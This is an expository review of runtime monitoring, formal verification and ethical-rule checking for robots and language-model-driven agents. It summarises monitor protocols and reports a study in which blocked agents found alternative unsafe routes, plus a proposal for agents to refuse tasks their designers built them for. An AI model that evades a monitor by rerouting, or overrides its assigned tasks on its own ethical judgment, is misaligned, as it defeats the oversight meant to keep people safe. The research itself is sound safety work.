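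Blocking an action is simple only before it begins. Once the arm has accepted a request, the monitor has to send a cancellation. If it only suppresses the arm's progress reports, the arm keeps moving and the program that sent the request stops receiving updates. Even when refusing a request, the monitor has to send a proper reply, or the program will wait forever.

The checks added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action in the simplest set-up. Across a benchmark of very short computing tasks, monitored runs typically took 6.5 times as long as unmonitored ones. The delay would hardly matter for a ten-second drive, but it could matter for a robot that issues many brief commands.

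Before the current language-driven robots existed, Costantini proposed that agents check themselves against ethical and other rules. These agents are written in logic-based languages, so a check can inspect their beliefs as well as their actions. A rule can specify the events that trigger a check, the property that should then hold during some period, and a repair if it does not. For example, a rule might require a care robot to call for help within a minute of a fall, and to call over a different network if it has not done so. Repairs can also replace part of the agent's software. Costantini notes that such an agent might sometimes refuse to do something its designers built it to do, because it has learned an ethical rule that forbids it in that context.

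A self-check relies on the agent's own perceptions, so a robot that fails to notice the fall never starts the check. An external monitor with its own camera might still detect the fall.

### Groups of robots and missing reports

A monitor attached to one robot cannot check a rule that applies to several robots together. Suppose four drones may send a combined maximum of 100 radio messages an hour, and each sends 30. The group has exceeded the limit by sending 120, but each drone's monitor counts only 30 and detects no violation.

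*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a surveillance swarm of four robots whose plans came from a language model. The group rules limited the swarm's total emissions, prohibited certain combinations of information, and required authorisation before any robot entered a sensitive zone. In some runs, the researchers deleted a report or jammed a robot. Monitors on the individual robots wrongly reported that the rules were being followed in all nine cases where the group was breaking one. A central monitor that evaluated whatever reports reached it made the same error in three of those cases.

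The researchers' own protocol gave no false all-clear. Each robot numbers its reports and regularly sends a short summary giving its latest report number and the time. A gap in the numbers shows that a report was lost, and a missing summary shows that the robot has gone silent. In either case the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "no violation".

Kekatos and colleagues prove that some such answer is unavoidable if an adversary can suppress messages, because no monitor can then always be correct, always give a definite answer and always meet its deadline. For example, three drones' reports may have arrived, and a report from the fourth would complete the evidence of a violation. The fourth drone may have sent that report and somebody jammed it, or it may have had nothing to report. The monitor has the same data in both cases, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. Unlike "not yet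 known", which concerns the future, this "unknown" concerns events that have already happened.

The summaries add little traffic. In one experiment they took up 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period (less than 7%), and leaving them out produced 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. Because the full protocol is cautious, it returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks, though many of those results came from runs with deliberate faults.

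A central monitor also needs a constant stream of reports. In *decentralised monitoring*, each robot's monitor evaluates the part of the formula that it can and passes on the rest. Bauer and Falcone's main example has three components, which could be robots A, B and C with the specification ◇(A docked ∧ B docked ∧ C docked), meaning that at some moment all three are at their charging stations. Suppose this happens at step 1:

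| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | C's monitor confirms that C is docked and sends A's monitor what remains: were A and B docked at step 1? |
| 2 | A's monitor looks up step 1, confirms that A was docked, and sends the question about B to B's monitor. |
| 3 | B's monitor confirms that B was docked, and the verdict is "satisfied". |

The verdict arrives two steps late. In general, the delay never exceeds the number of monitors. In simulations with three components, the average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 of a step. For random formulas, the monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central system, and for common types of specification they sent 4% to 22% as many. These figures count messages rather than bytes, and a message that contains part of a formula may be longer than a plain sensor report.

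Bauer and Falcone had cars and aircraft in mind, where components share a synchronised network and every message arrives by the next step. Mobile robots on a radio link have no such guarantee, and their clocks drift. If two drones' clocks may differ by 50 milliseconds, nobody can tell from their records which of two events 20 milliseconds apart came first. Koll and Abbas (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*, provide an algorithm for this setting and intend it for drone fleets, among other uses. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends central monitoring for systems in which a human operator makes the strategic decisions and the parts otherwise act autonomously.

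### Checking what language and vision models propose

Monitoring suits robots driven by large neural networks because a monitor can check a proposed movement without an explanation of how the network produced it. In 2026, several groups added a check between the model and the motors.

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to score each short sequence of movements that a vision-language-action model proposes. If the score is too low, the model has to propose another. On simulated tasks for a robot arm, this raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Each check took 184 milliseconds, and about 2% of the bad sequences passed. The network learned from estimates of how well a sequence would turn out, with penalties for collisions and dropped objects, and does not check sequences against a formula. A pass is therefore a prediction of success rather than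 evidence that the robot will keep a particular rule.

*RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) bases the check on measurements. When a robot's usual controller fails, a language model takes over and proposes five actions at each decision. Ordinary code calculates where each action would move the gripper and how far that is from the objects that the model's tools have measured. The same model then uses these numbers to choose among the five. It is not given the reasoning behind the proposals, because a model's own explanations easily sway its choices. On a physical robot, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 75%.

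The improvement is so large because errors accumulate over a task. If each decision is correct 90% of the time, ten in a row are all correct only 35% of the time, but at 97% this rises to 74%. The method makes errors rarer but doesn't rule any out, because the code only reports the numbers and the language model still makes the final choice.

A more basic limit of runtime monitoring is that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the survey of 38 studies, still finds it the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents built from language models. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without an error or a safety violation. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route to a goal, the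 agents found another.

That result comes from a single study of software agents that carry out transactions, and the survey says it needs independent replication. The 5% figure can't be assumed to hold for robots. The mechanism could easily carry over, though, because blocking an action leaves the agent's goal in place. If a monitor stops a delivery robot from taking a short cut through an operating theatre, the robot may go through an isolation ward instead, and there may be no rule against that.

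One response is to check commitments as well as movements. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot teams, including twelve robots in a factory scenario. A language model or another planner may propose that a robot take a part to a workstation. Before the proposal becomes part of the plan, a conventional program checks that the earlier tasks are complete, that the robot can do the job and has enough charge, and that no other robot has reserved the workstation. If no proposal passes, the team makes no new commitment in that round.

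Tang and colleagues prove that a proposal that passes the program's checks cannot break the constraints those checks cover. The proof assumes that the shared mission record never shows conditions as better than they are, for example that no battery holds less charge than the record shows. It covers the plan but not the robots' physical safety, which Tang and colleagues leave to the software that controls movement. In their tests, the checks reduced invalid commitments, duplicate assignments and conflicts over reserved equipment.

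### When a violation comes too late

A monitor for □ ¬contact ("contact never occurs") returns "violated" at the moment of contact, when the verdict is useful only to investigators. This is a serious objection to relying on monitors for embodied agents, because a robot cannot undo an injury the way a computer system can often reverse a bad transaction.

The usual solution is to monitor a condition that fails earlier. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes factory robots that run at full speed when people are far away, slow down as they approach, and stop when they come too close. The required distance allows for the person's movement, the robot's reaction and stopping times, and errors in both measured positions. In the warehouse example, the condition fails when the robot and the person are still 5 metres apart. If the robot starts its stopping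 procedure at once, it travels 1.75 metres before stopping while the person walks 3 metres, which leaves 25 centimetres between them.

The monitor's delay uses up some of this space. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers about 1 centimetre in 8 milliseconds, but 22 centimetres during one of the 184-millisecond checks by Sun and colleagues. Qin and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure how long a robot takes to detect that conditions have changed and how quickly a human can override it.

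Another approach is to check each action before it takes effect. This works very well when the constraint concerns the robot's own actions. For example, a monitor between the program and the camera can block every command to record in an occupied bathroom. Checking each action works less well when the harm develops slowly. An arm may grip a glass badly and drop it several seconds later, after a series of movements that each looked harmless. Sun and colleagues try to catch such cases by also penalising the movements that came shortly before a failure in the training data.

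Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when they collected 520 failures of a robot controller. Some failures, such as pushing an object out of reach, could not be reversed, so for those the language model takes over at the last normal moment before the movement that causes the failure. They could find that moment because they had recordings of what happened next, whereas a robot at work would have to recognise it in advance.

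Early warnings also depend on assumptions about the world. The warehouse rule assumes the robot can stop in 1.5 seconds. If a worn brake makes it take 2.5 seconds, the person can walk another 1.2 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the 25-centimetre margin.

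## How far a model of the world can be trusted

The warehouse rule fails when a brake wears because the stopping time in the rule no longer describes the robot. Proofs about a closed loop, a group of agents or a set of shared rules all depend on similar descriptions of the physical world. Sceptics doubt that any such description is good enough to support a guarantee. Defenders reply that an incomplete model can still be useful as long as people know what it assumes.

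### A theorem about all programs

Jilk, who compared a verified decision-maker to a homunculus, also makes the sceptic's case more generally. An agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions and perceptions so far. A standard of conduct is a set of acceptable histories. An agent meets the standard if, after every acceptable history, it chooses an action that keeps the history acceptable whatever it perceives next.

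Jilk proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it meets such a standard. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, from 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a care robot might run another program in the background and start filming in the bathroom if that program ever halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a robot will ever film there could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

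Jilk's printed proof has a gap: it assumes that for every possible next perception, some action is acceptable, but the agent has to act before that perception arrives. Suppose a robot must drive if the doorway will stay empty and wait if somebody is about to step in. Each case has an acceptable action, but no single action is acceptable in both. No agent can meet this standard, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct, and the theorem fails. The theorem holds if some program can always find an action that is acceptable whatever happens next.

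Even when repaired, the theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular agent. Jilk grants this and gives the example of an agent that never acts. Such proofs may take a lot of work, and a developer has to redo them whenever the software changes. But engineers choose which programs to build, and a regulator can refuse to license any robot whose maker supplies no proof. Checkers already exist for some restricted classes, such as belief-desire-intention agents with a few yes-or-no perceptions, and neural controllers over a fixed number of steps.

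Jilk also describes getting around the theorem by putting a filter between the program and the motors that lets only acceptable actions through. Engineers could verify the filter by hand, and it would not have to change when the agent learned something new. The monitors that block forbidden actions work on the same principle.

### Predictions and limits

Jilk also argues, without relying on computability, that nobody can absolutely guarantee good outcomes. People care about outcomes, so somebody has to work out which actions lead to them, and Jilk holds that this "requires successful and complete models of the world". Physics is incomplete, and even known laws often allow only limited prediction, as with three bodies that attract one another by gravity. A robot among people would also need models from psychology and sociology, which are much less successful than those of physics.

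This is correct for an unconditional guarantee. A conditional guarantee needs much less, because it can rest on limits to behaviour instead of predictions of it. For example, the formula for a safe gap between two cars assumes only that the front car will not brake harder than a stated rate. It covers every driver who stays within that limit, without predicting when or why they will brake.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) gives an example from spaceflight in which Abate and colleagues used a backup controller to keep a test vehicle on the ground within a required line of sight. Their guarantee holds if the vehicle behaves as their equations describe, disturbances stay below a limit and the actuators perform as specified. Extending the guarantee to capturing a satellite would require further models of contact and momentum.

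How often such conditions fail and whether anybody notices are still in dispute. Answering these questions requires measurement, and Jilk's argument is purely theoretical.

### Handing over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a proof, a simulation and an experiment on the same task. A robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted a handover success rate of 95% for factory use and 60% for research use.

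The first formal model assumed that the person did everything correctly and that the sensors were right 95% of the time, which was a guess. The model checker PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995% for this model. The simulation, which ran the robot's real control code, succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. Ten volunteers then took the leg from the robot ten times each, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded.

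| Method | First result | Main errors | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 100.0% | the robot never dropped the leg, and its sensors had repeated chances to get it right | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | the robot dropped the leg too often, and the person always pulled firmly | 87.8% |
| Experiment | 88% | | |

The simulation showed that the leg could slip from the robot's hand, which the formal model had left out. In tests on the physical robot, this happened in about 3% of attempts, compared with 20% in the simulation. The simulation had also underestimated a problem, because some volunteers pulled too gently for the pressure sensor. The researchers therefore lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1.

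The most instructive error was in the structure of the formal model, so better numbers alone could not have corrected it. When Webster and colleagues replaced their guesses about the sensors with measured rates, PRISM still calculated a success rate of almost 100%. The model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly until all three were correct, and treated each reading as a new chance. But the measured rates were for whole handovers, not single readings. When each sensor had only one chance per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%, and adding dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%.

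The simulation also exposed a fault nobody had considered. In one of 500 later runs, the control software crashed while waiting for the motion planner. If the real robot crashes equally often, 100 experiments have only an 18% chance of showing it. Including the crash brought the formal result to 88.0%.

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both models to fit the same 100 trials. The final formal result, 0.880, is the product of the measured rates (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998). The trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 93%, and one volunteer accounted for four of the twelve failures. They show that the robot meets the 60% requirement and probably misses the 95% one, but not that the corrected models would predict what happens with untrained people.

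PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the robot obeys the safety requirement not to let go if the person is not ready, but this requirement remained untested. The model was built on the assumption that the sensors never wrongly report that a person is ready, because no such error had occurred in the experiments. The error could not have occurred there, since every volunteer was ready every time. The simulation could not detect it either, because its check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors did.

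### Catching a rocket motor

In the handover study, the researchers used experiments to correct their models, but in the study of a robot arm that catches space debris, they changed the requirements instead. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* describes how the arm grips the nozzle of a small rocket motor and pulls it towards a spacecraft. The researchers proved that the software picks the best-scoring grasp among those it has calculated, then tried the whole manoeuvre in a simulator and on two robot arms in a laboratory.

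One requirement was a grip of 180 newtons. The simulated gripper achieved this, but the physical gripper, whose maximum was 180 newtons, did not always reach it. The physical arm's safety mode also cut the pull short. The researchers loosened the requirements for both grip and pull, allowing any grip between 100 and 180 newtons and reducing the minimum pull by a third. The proof about choosing a grasp remained valid because it does not involve force. That proof also applied to a rewritten version of the program, in which simplified functions replaced library code that the verification tool could not handle.

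Loosening the requirements may have been reasonable, because the researchers determined the new range of forces by experiment, and the target slipped away when they reduced the grip to 40 newtons. But the target was motionless relative to the spacecraft in both the simulation and the laboratory. A tumbling rocket motor might need a much firmer grip, and neither set of tests could have revealed this. The researchers acknowledge that a system in orbit would need some way to check that its target is not moving.

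### Measuring the gap

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. It can produce false confidence, when a simulation hides real failures, or false alarms, when it shows failures that do not occur in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both with one small model car. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images, and a conventional system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. On an easy course neither system ever failed. The harder tests gave these numbers of failed runs:

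| Test | Real car | Simulation | Real car with virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the tests in the last column, a real car drove while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. These tests reproduced the real results much better than full simulation did. Once the planner was given the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded, so the failures in the first row came from perception.

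The simulator's physics was also inaccurate. At the same throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. Yet once the planner knew where the obstacles were, the simulated and real paths nearly matched. The samples are small, and chance could explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain the one between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5. The results suggest caution about proofs that depend on an artificial camera, such as those for the braking car. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly reported that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning but not perception.

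Results for robot arms look better at first. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a common measure, the correlation between scores in simulation and in the real world. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, but the simulator ranked the policies correctly. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high but also correlated strongly with real ones.

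To verify that a robot meets a required success rate, a simulator must predict the rate itself, whereas a developer choosing between two policies needs only the right ranking. A simulator that put every policy's success rate 10 points too high would correlate perfectly with reality, but it would pass a robot with a true rate of 85% under a 95% requirement. Simulated and real results can also agree less closely on individual trials than on policies' overall success rates. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real trial and its simulated copy may correlate poorly, in which case thousands of simulated runs add little information to a few real ones. A simulator that looks realistic may still predict badly, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging simulators by paired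 simulated and real measurements.

### Simulated people

Models of people have received less attention than models of sensors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Of these, 56 dealt with cameras, but only 12 dealt with making pedestrians and other vulnerable road users realistic.

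The choice of model can change the result of a test. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) replaced a simulator's rule-based pedestrians with ones that, like real people, were more willing to cross when an approaching car would take longer to reach them. The driverless car then braked abruptly less often. The rule-based pedestrians had made the car look worse, but according to the paper, unrealistic pedestrians can also hide real risks. In *PopNavShift* (2026), which tests how robots move through simulated crowds, changing the assumptions about pedestrians changed the ranking of some of the robots' controllers. Its synthetic populations are not calibrated on real people.

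A model can also get average behaviour right but misjudge how much behaviour varies. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026), researchers trained a robot to interact with simulated fish and then put it in a tank with live ones. Every model they tried made the fish too uniform. The same error would matter a great deal in a safety proof about people, because accidents tend to involve unusual behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a corridor walk at 1.3 metres per second on average and that a robot can cope with anyone slower than 1.9. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one person in 740 is too fast for the robot, but if the true standard deviation is 0.3, about one in 44 is.

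A model of the world can also be wrong about how people react to a machine. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users of a cooking assistant with human participants. The simulated users matched most human behaviour but spoke to the assistant much more often. A robot that relied on people to tell it about problems would therefore do better in such a simulation than in a real kitchen.

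### Three divided by the rate

If models are this unreliable, one alternative is to test the real system in many chosen situations, but it is hard to know when enough have been tested. Ten features of a street, such as the weather and the number of cyclists, give nearly ten million combinations if each has five possible values. Zheng and colleagues report that one traditional measure of coverage, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, correlates only weakly with finding defects. They prefer to measure which objects, spatial relations and interactions the tests include. Language models can now write many scenarios, but some are physically impossible.

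Another alternative is to count failures in ordinary operation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of T hours without a failure is then

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To support the claim that the rate is below λ with 95% confidence, the observed run of good hours must have had a probability of at most 5% if the rate were λ or higher. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. The required number of failure-free hours is therefore three divided by the rate:

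| Failure rate to be supported | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running non-stop | A thousand robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 divided by the rate. The last row gives the usual aviation standard for catastrophic failures, according to *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018). Driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, according to the 2026 review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues. A large fleet can drive that far, but doing so exposes the public to the failures being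 counted.

The rule also applies to single trials. The gaze sensor in the handover study made no errors in 98 attempts, so the researchers set its error rate to zero in the corrected model. But the true error rate could be as high as three divided by 98, or about 3%.

### New surroundings and new peers

Operating hours include hazards that nobody thought to model, but they support a failure rate only for the mix of conditions the robots worked in. Suppose a fleet has run for 3 million hours without a failure, 0.1% of them on ice. The whole record supports a rate below one failure per million hours, but the 3,000 hours on ice support only a rate below one per thousand. If the fleet moves to a city where the roads are icy 10% of the time, the old record supports only an overall rate below about one failure per 10,000 hours, a limit a hundred times weaker than before.

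Other agents can weaken the evidence in the same way, even if the robots stay in one city. When a company doubles its fleet, each robot meets more copies of itself, as Waymo's cars did when they honked at one another in their car park. Fleet growth also undermines the assumption that failures are independent. A thousand robots running the same program may all fail in the same hour, for example because a power cut leaves them all needing help from the same remote staff. A software change also restarts the count, as it does for road tests.

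A proof can become outdated too, but people can check its written assumptions. If a proof assumes a certain braking distance, engineers can measure that distance on ice before they send the fleet there. A record of operating hours does not show which features of the old city kept the robots safe.

Certification has a similar weakness. Fisher, Collins and colleagues say that current methods often assume a finite, unchanging set of hazards that experts can identify in advance. They propose that a robot should carry a description of the limits within which it was certified and keep checking whether it is still inside them. For example, if a sensor should deliver 20 readings a second and delivers only 10, the robot can treat it as faulty. A sensor that delivers wrong readings on time is harder to notice.

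### Keeping a record of broken assumptions

Proofs and operating records can support each other. Suppose a proof shows that a delivery robot injures nobody as long as a published list of assumptions holds. Injuries can then happen only when an assumption fails, so engineers can estimate separately how often assumptions fail and how often a failure leads to injury. With invented numbers, 30,000 hours in service without a broken assumption would support a rate of at most one failure per 10,000 hours. If the engineers also broke the assumptions deliberately in 300 staged tests, with dummies in place of people, and no dummy was harmed, this would support a chance of injury of at most 1% per failure. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one injury per million hours.

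Supporting the same rate by counting injuries alone would take 3 million failure-free hours. The combined figure is slightly less certain, with at least 90% confidence, because either estimate may be wrong. It also depends on staged failures resembling real ones, monitors detecting when an assumption fails, and the list leaving out nothing important.

Companies rarely publish the information needed for such a calculation. Waymo, for example, has refused to disclose how many remote operators it has per car. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers document their operational assumptions, test conditions and known limitations in a standard form. They also want engineers to use violations observed in service to update their verification models.

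Such records could settle much of the dispute. If a robot causes harm while every assumption on its list holds, the list or the model was incomplete. Defenders of verification should expect such cases to become rare as engineers correct their models, at least in restricted places such as warehouses and hospital corridors. A sceptic would expect each new city, season or type of agent the robot meets to keep producing them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment as an open challenge for the field.

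## Whether ethical constraints can be stated precisely enough to check

Even with a perfect model of a hospital, an engineer would still have to decide what to prove about the robots in it. "Never collide" is easy to state because what counts as a collision doesn't change with place or time. Many ethical constraints are harder to state precisely. A robot that finds somebody on the floor should call for help, but perhaps not if the person is alert and says no. Whether a robot should start lifting a patient may depend on whether a second robot will take the other side. When two robots pass the same fallen visitor, one should stop, but neither has more reason to than the other.

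An engineer can write the duty to stop as a formula about the pair:

□ (visitor fallen → ◇ (robot 1 helps ∨ robot 2 helps))

If both robots drive past and never come back, the pair has failed, but the formula does not determine which robot did wrong or what an inspector should have looked for in either program.

### Rules with "unless"

Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed SLEEC, a language for constraints with exceptions, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* how they designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule has a trigger, a response and usually a time limit, followed by any number of "unless" clauses. If the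 conditions of several clauses are true at once, the last of those clauses applies. If that clause specifies no response, the rule requires nothing.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the language to a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules, slightly reworded, are:

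| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | none |
| Fall | a person is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | unless the person does not agree, then do not call for 4 minutes |

Both rules look sensible, but they can conflict. If the user falls at 12:00 and does not want anyone called, the fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm then sounds at 12:01, the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03.

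A model checker finds such conflicts automatically. It turns each rule into a small process that permits or blocks events as time passes, then runs the two processes side by side. A call can happen only if both permit it. The checker searches every order and timing of events for a point where the processes are stuck, and the path to that point is the counterexample. Here they are stuck at 12:03, because the smoke rule requires a call before any more time passes and the fall rule forbids it.

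Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This lets the robot in the example call at 12:01, but it works only if the user falls before the alarm sounds. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00, the robot has not yet called, and the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help. The robot must call by 12:02 but may not call before 12:02:30, so the revised rules still conflict by the definition that Getir Yaman and colleagues use. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this situation. Calinescu and colleagues also describe an implementation in which the smoke alarm overrides the ban. That priority would solve the problem, but the revised rules do not include it.

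Another tool, which examines the whole set of rules together, exposed a worse fault. The fall rule treated an unconscious person like somebody who had refused, because an unconscious person cannot agree. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a way to detect whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

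The revised rule still captures only a little of what it means to respect a refusal. After one minute, the robot may call against the user's wishes without breaking the rule. SLEEC requires a time limit on every "do not", because an unlimited ban would disable the action permanently. So when the engineers shortened the ban to reconcile two rules, they also shortened the time for which the robot must respect the user's refusal.

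These tools find real mistakes. Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology to write rules for a robot that helps people dress, and added some of their own. The software found three conflicts and six redundancies among the 21 rules, and the experts accepted all nine as genuine. The conflicts mostly arose because different experts wrote the same rule using different names for the same thing. After the repairs, 16 rules remained. The software can then check a design against the rules. One draft design for the home-care robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the checker produced a run in which the call came after five minutes instead of four.

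### Contexts and rankings

Writing every exception as an "unless" clause soon becomes unwieldy. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the agent's values change with the situation. Each context consists of a condition, such as "it is night", and the changes to the values that apply while the condition is true. In the paper's simplest example, a smart home gains 1 point for having the lights off and loses 10 if people cannot see. In the evening, switching off the lights would score −9, so they stay on. At night, when people are asleep, there is no penalty for darkness, so the home switches the lights off.

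A larger smart home was built in two versions. The utilitarian version adds up the value of all the consequences. The Kantian version first rules out any action that uses a person only as a means to another's end. When noisy children stop a parent from watching television, the utilitarian home turns on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian home does not, but it does turn on the console if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents.

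With AJPF, the checker for belief-desire-intention agents, Dennis and colleagues proved one property of both homes across every combination and sequence of contexts:

□ (B fire ⇒ ◇ D evacuate)

D means that the agent has attempted the action. A family could change its views on screen time and have a checker confirm that the home still evacuates in a fire. The approach assumes that contexts that apply at the same time never assign different values to the same thing, so somebody has to resolve clashes such as the one between the smoke alarm and the refusal before the software runs.

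*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) ranks ethical principles by priority instead of writing exceptions to them. Its program compares actions by the most important principle on which they differ, much like the aircraft that ranks emergency plans. If an attacker asks where somebody is, a truthful answer endangers a life (priority 100) and a false one violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program lies. If two actions violate exactly the same principles, the program reports that it cannot decide.

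The case of a user who falls and refuses help shows the limits of this approach. Because protection of life ranks above autonomy, the program would overrule a refusal if, and only if, it classified the fall as a danger to life. The software that classifies falls, rather than the ranking, therefore determines the answer to a moral question: how much risk people may accept for themselves. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their program cannot tell whether its description of a situation is correct.

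### What an agent ought to do

All of these rules describe what an agent does. *Deontic logic* adds operators for what it ought to do, so an engineer can compare the two. In the version the philosopher John Horty developed in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), an agent ought to ensure that A is true if every one of its best available actions guarantees A.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapt this idea to agents that learn a policy from rewards. They define the quality of an action K as

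Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × (highest Q of any action available at m′)

The sum weights each situation m′ that may follow K by its probability. The best actions are those with the highest Q. A learning agent calculates the value of its options in the same way, so its rewards determine its obligations.

A learned policy covers a series of decisions, so a definition of obligation that considers only the first move can miss some obligations. Suppose a robot's best first move is to enter a room, but only because it can then close the door behind it. Entering alone does not guarantee a closed door, since the robot might leave it open. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore also define a *strategic* obligation to ensure A, which holds when every optimal policy ensures A. Every optimal policy in this example closes the door, so the robot has a strategic obligation to close it.

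Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other square of the grid, so it learns to take the shortest route. Each move succeeds with a probability of 70%, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground, and write this as an obligation:

the drone ought to ensure that P(never enters the playground) ≥ 0.75

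One algorithm checks whether the optimal policies satisfy the ethical constraint, and can handle models with tens of thousands of states. If they don't, another algorithm adjusts the policy to satisfy it while keeping as much reward as possible.

Calling the result an obligation is odd, because if the most rewarding route crosses the playground, the logic gives the drone no duty to avoid it. The check is useful because it reveals that the rewards omit something the designers care about. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates rewards from obligations more clearly, using rewards to represent the mission and a logical formula to represent the norm. Its algorithm searches among the policies that satisfy the formula for one with a high reward, though it may miss the best one. In one example, a care robot's rewards favour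 finishing the morning's tasks quickly, while its norms let the person linger over coffee.

The threshold of 0.75 also needs a justification. It allows the drone to enter the playground on one flight in four, which gives a 94% chance of at least one visit in ten flights. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components. Those rates help to show how reliable a drone can be, but not how often the children's parents should have to accept a visit.

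### Whiff and Poof

Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the uncertainty in the model. That may be good enough for passers-by. It can go badly wrong when the other agent is making the same kind of calculation, as a case by the philosopher Donald Regan shows. Horty discusses it in his book. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. The value of the outcome, which is the same for both, depends on who pushes:

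| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

The agents could be two hospital robots beside a patient who has fallen. If both lift, the patient is soon back in bed. If neither does, the patient waits for a nurse. If only one lifts, the patient falls again.

Suppose neither pushes. Whiff could only have made things worse by pushing alone, because the value would have dropped from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Each has done the best possible given what the other did, so the outcome is an equilibrium, even though together they could have achieved 10.

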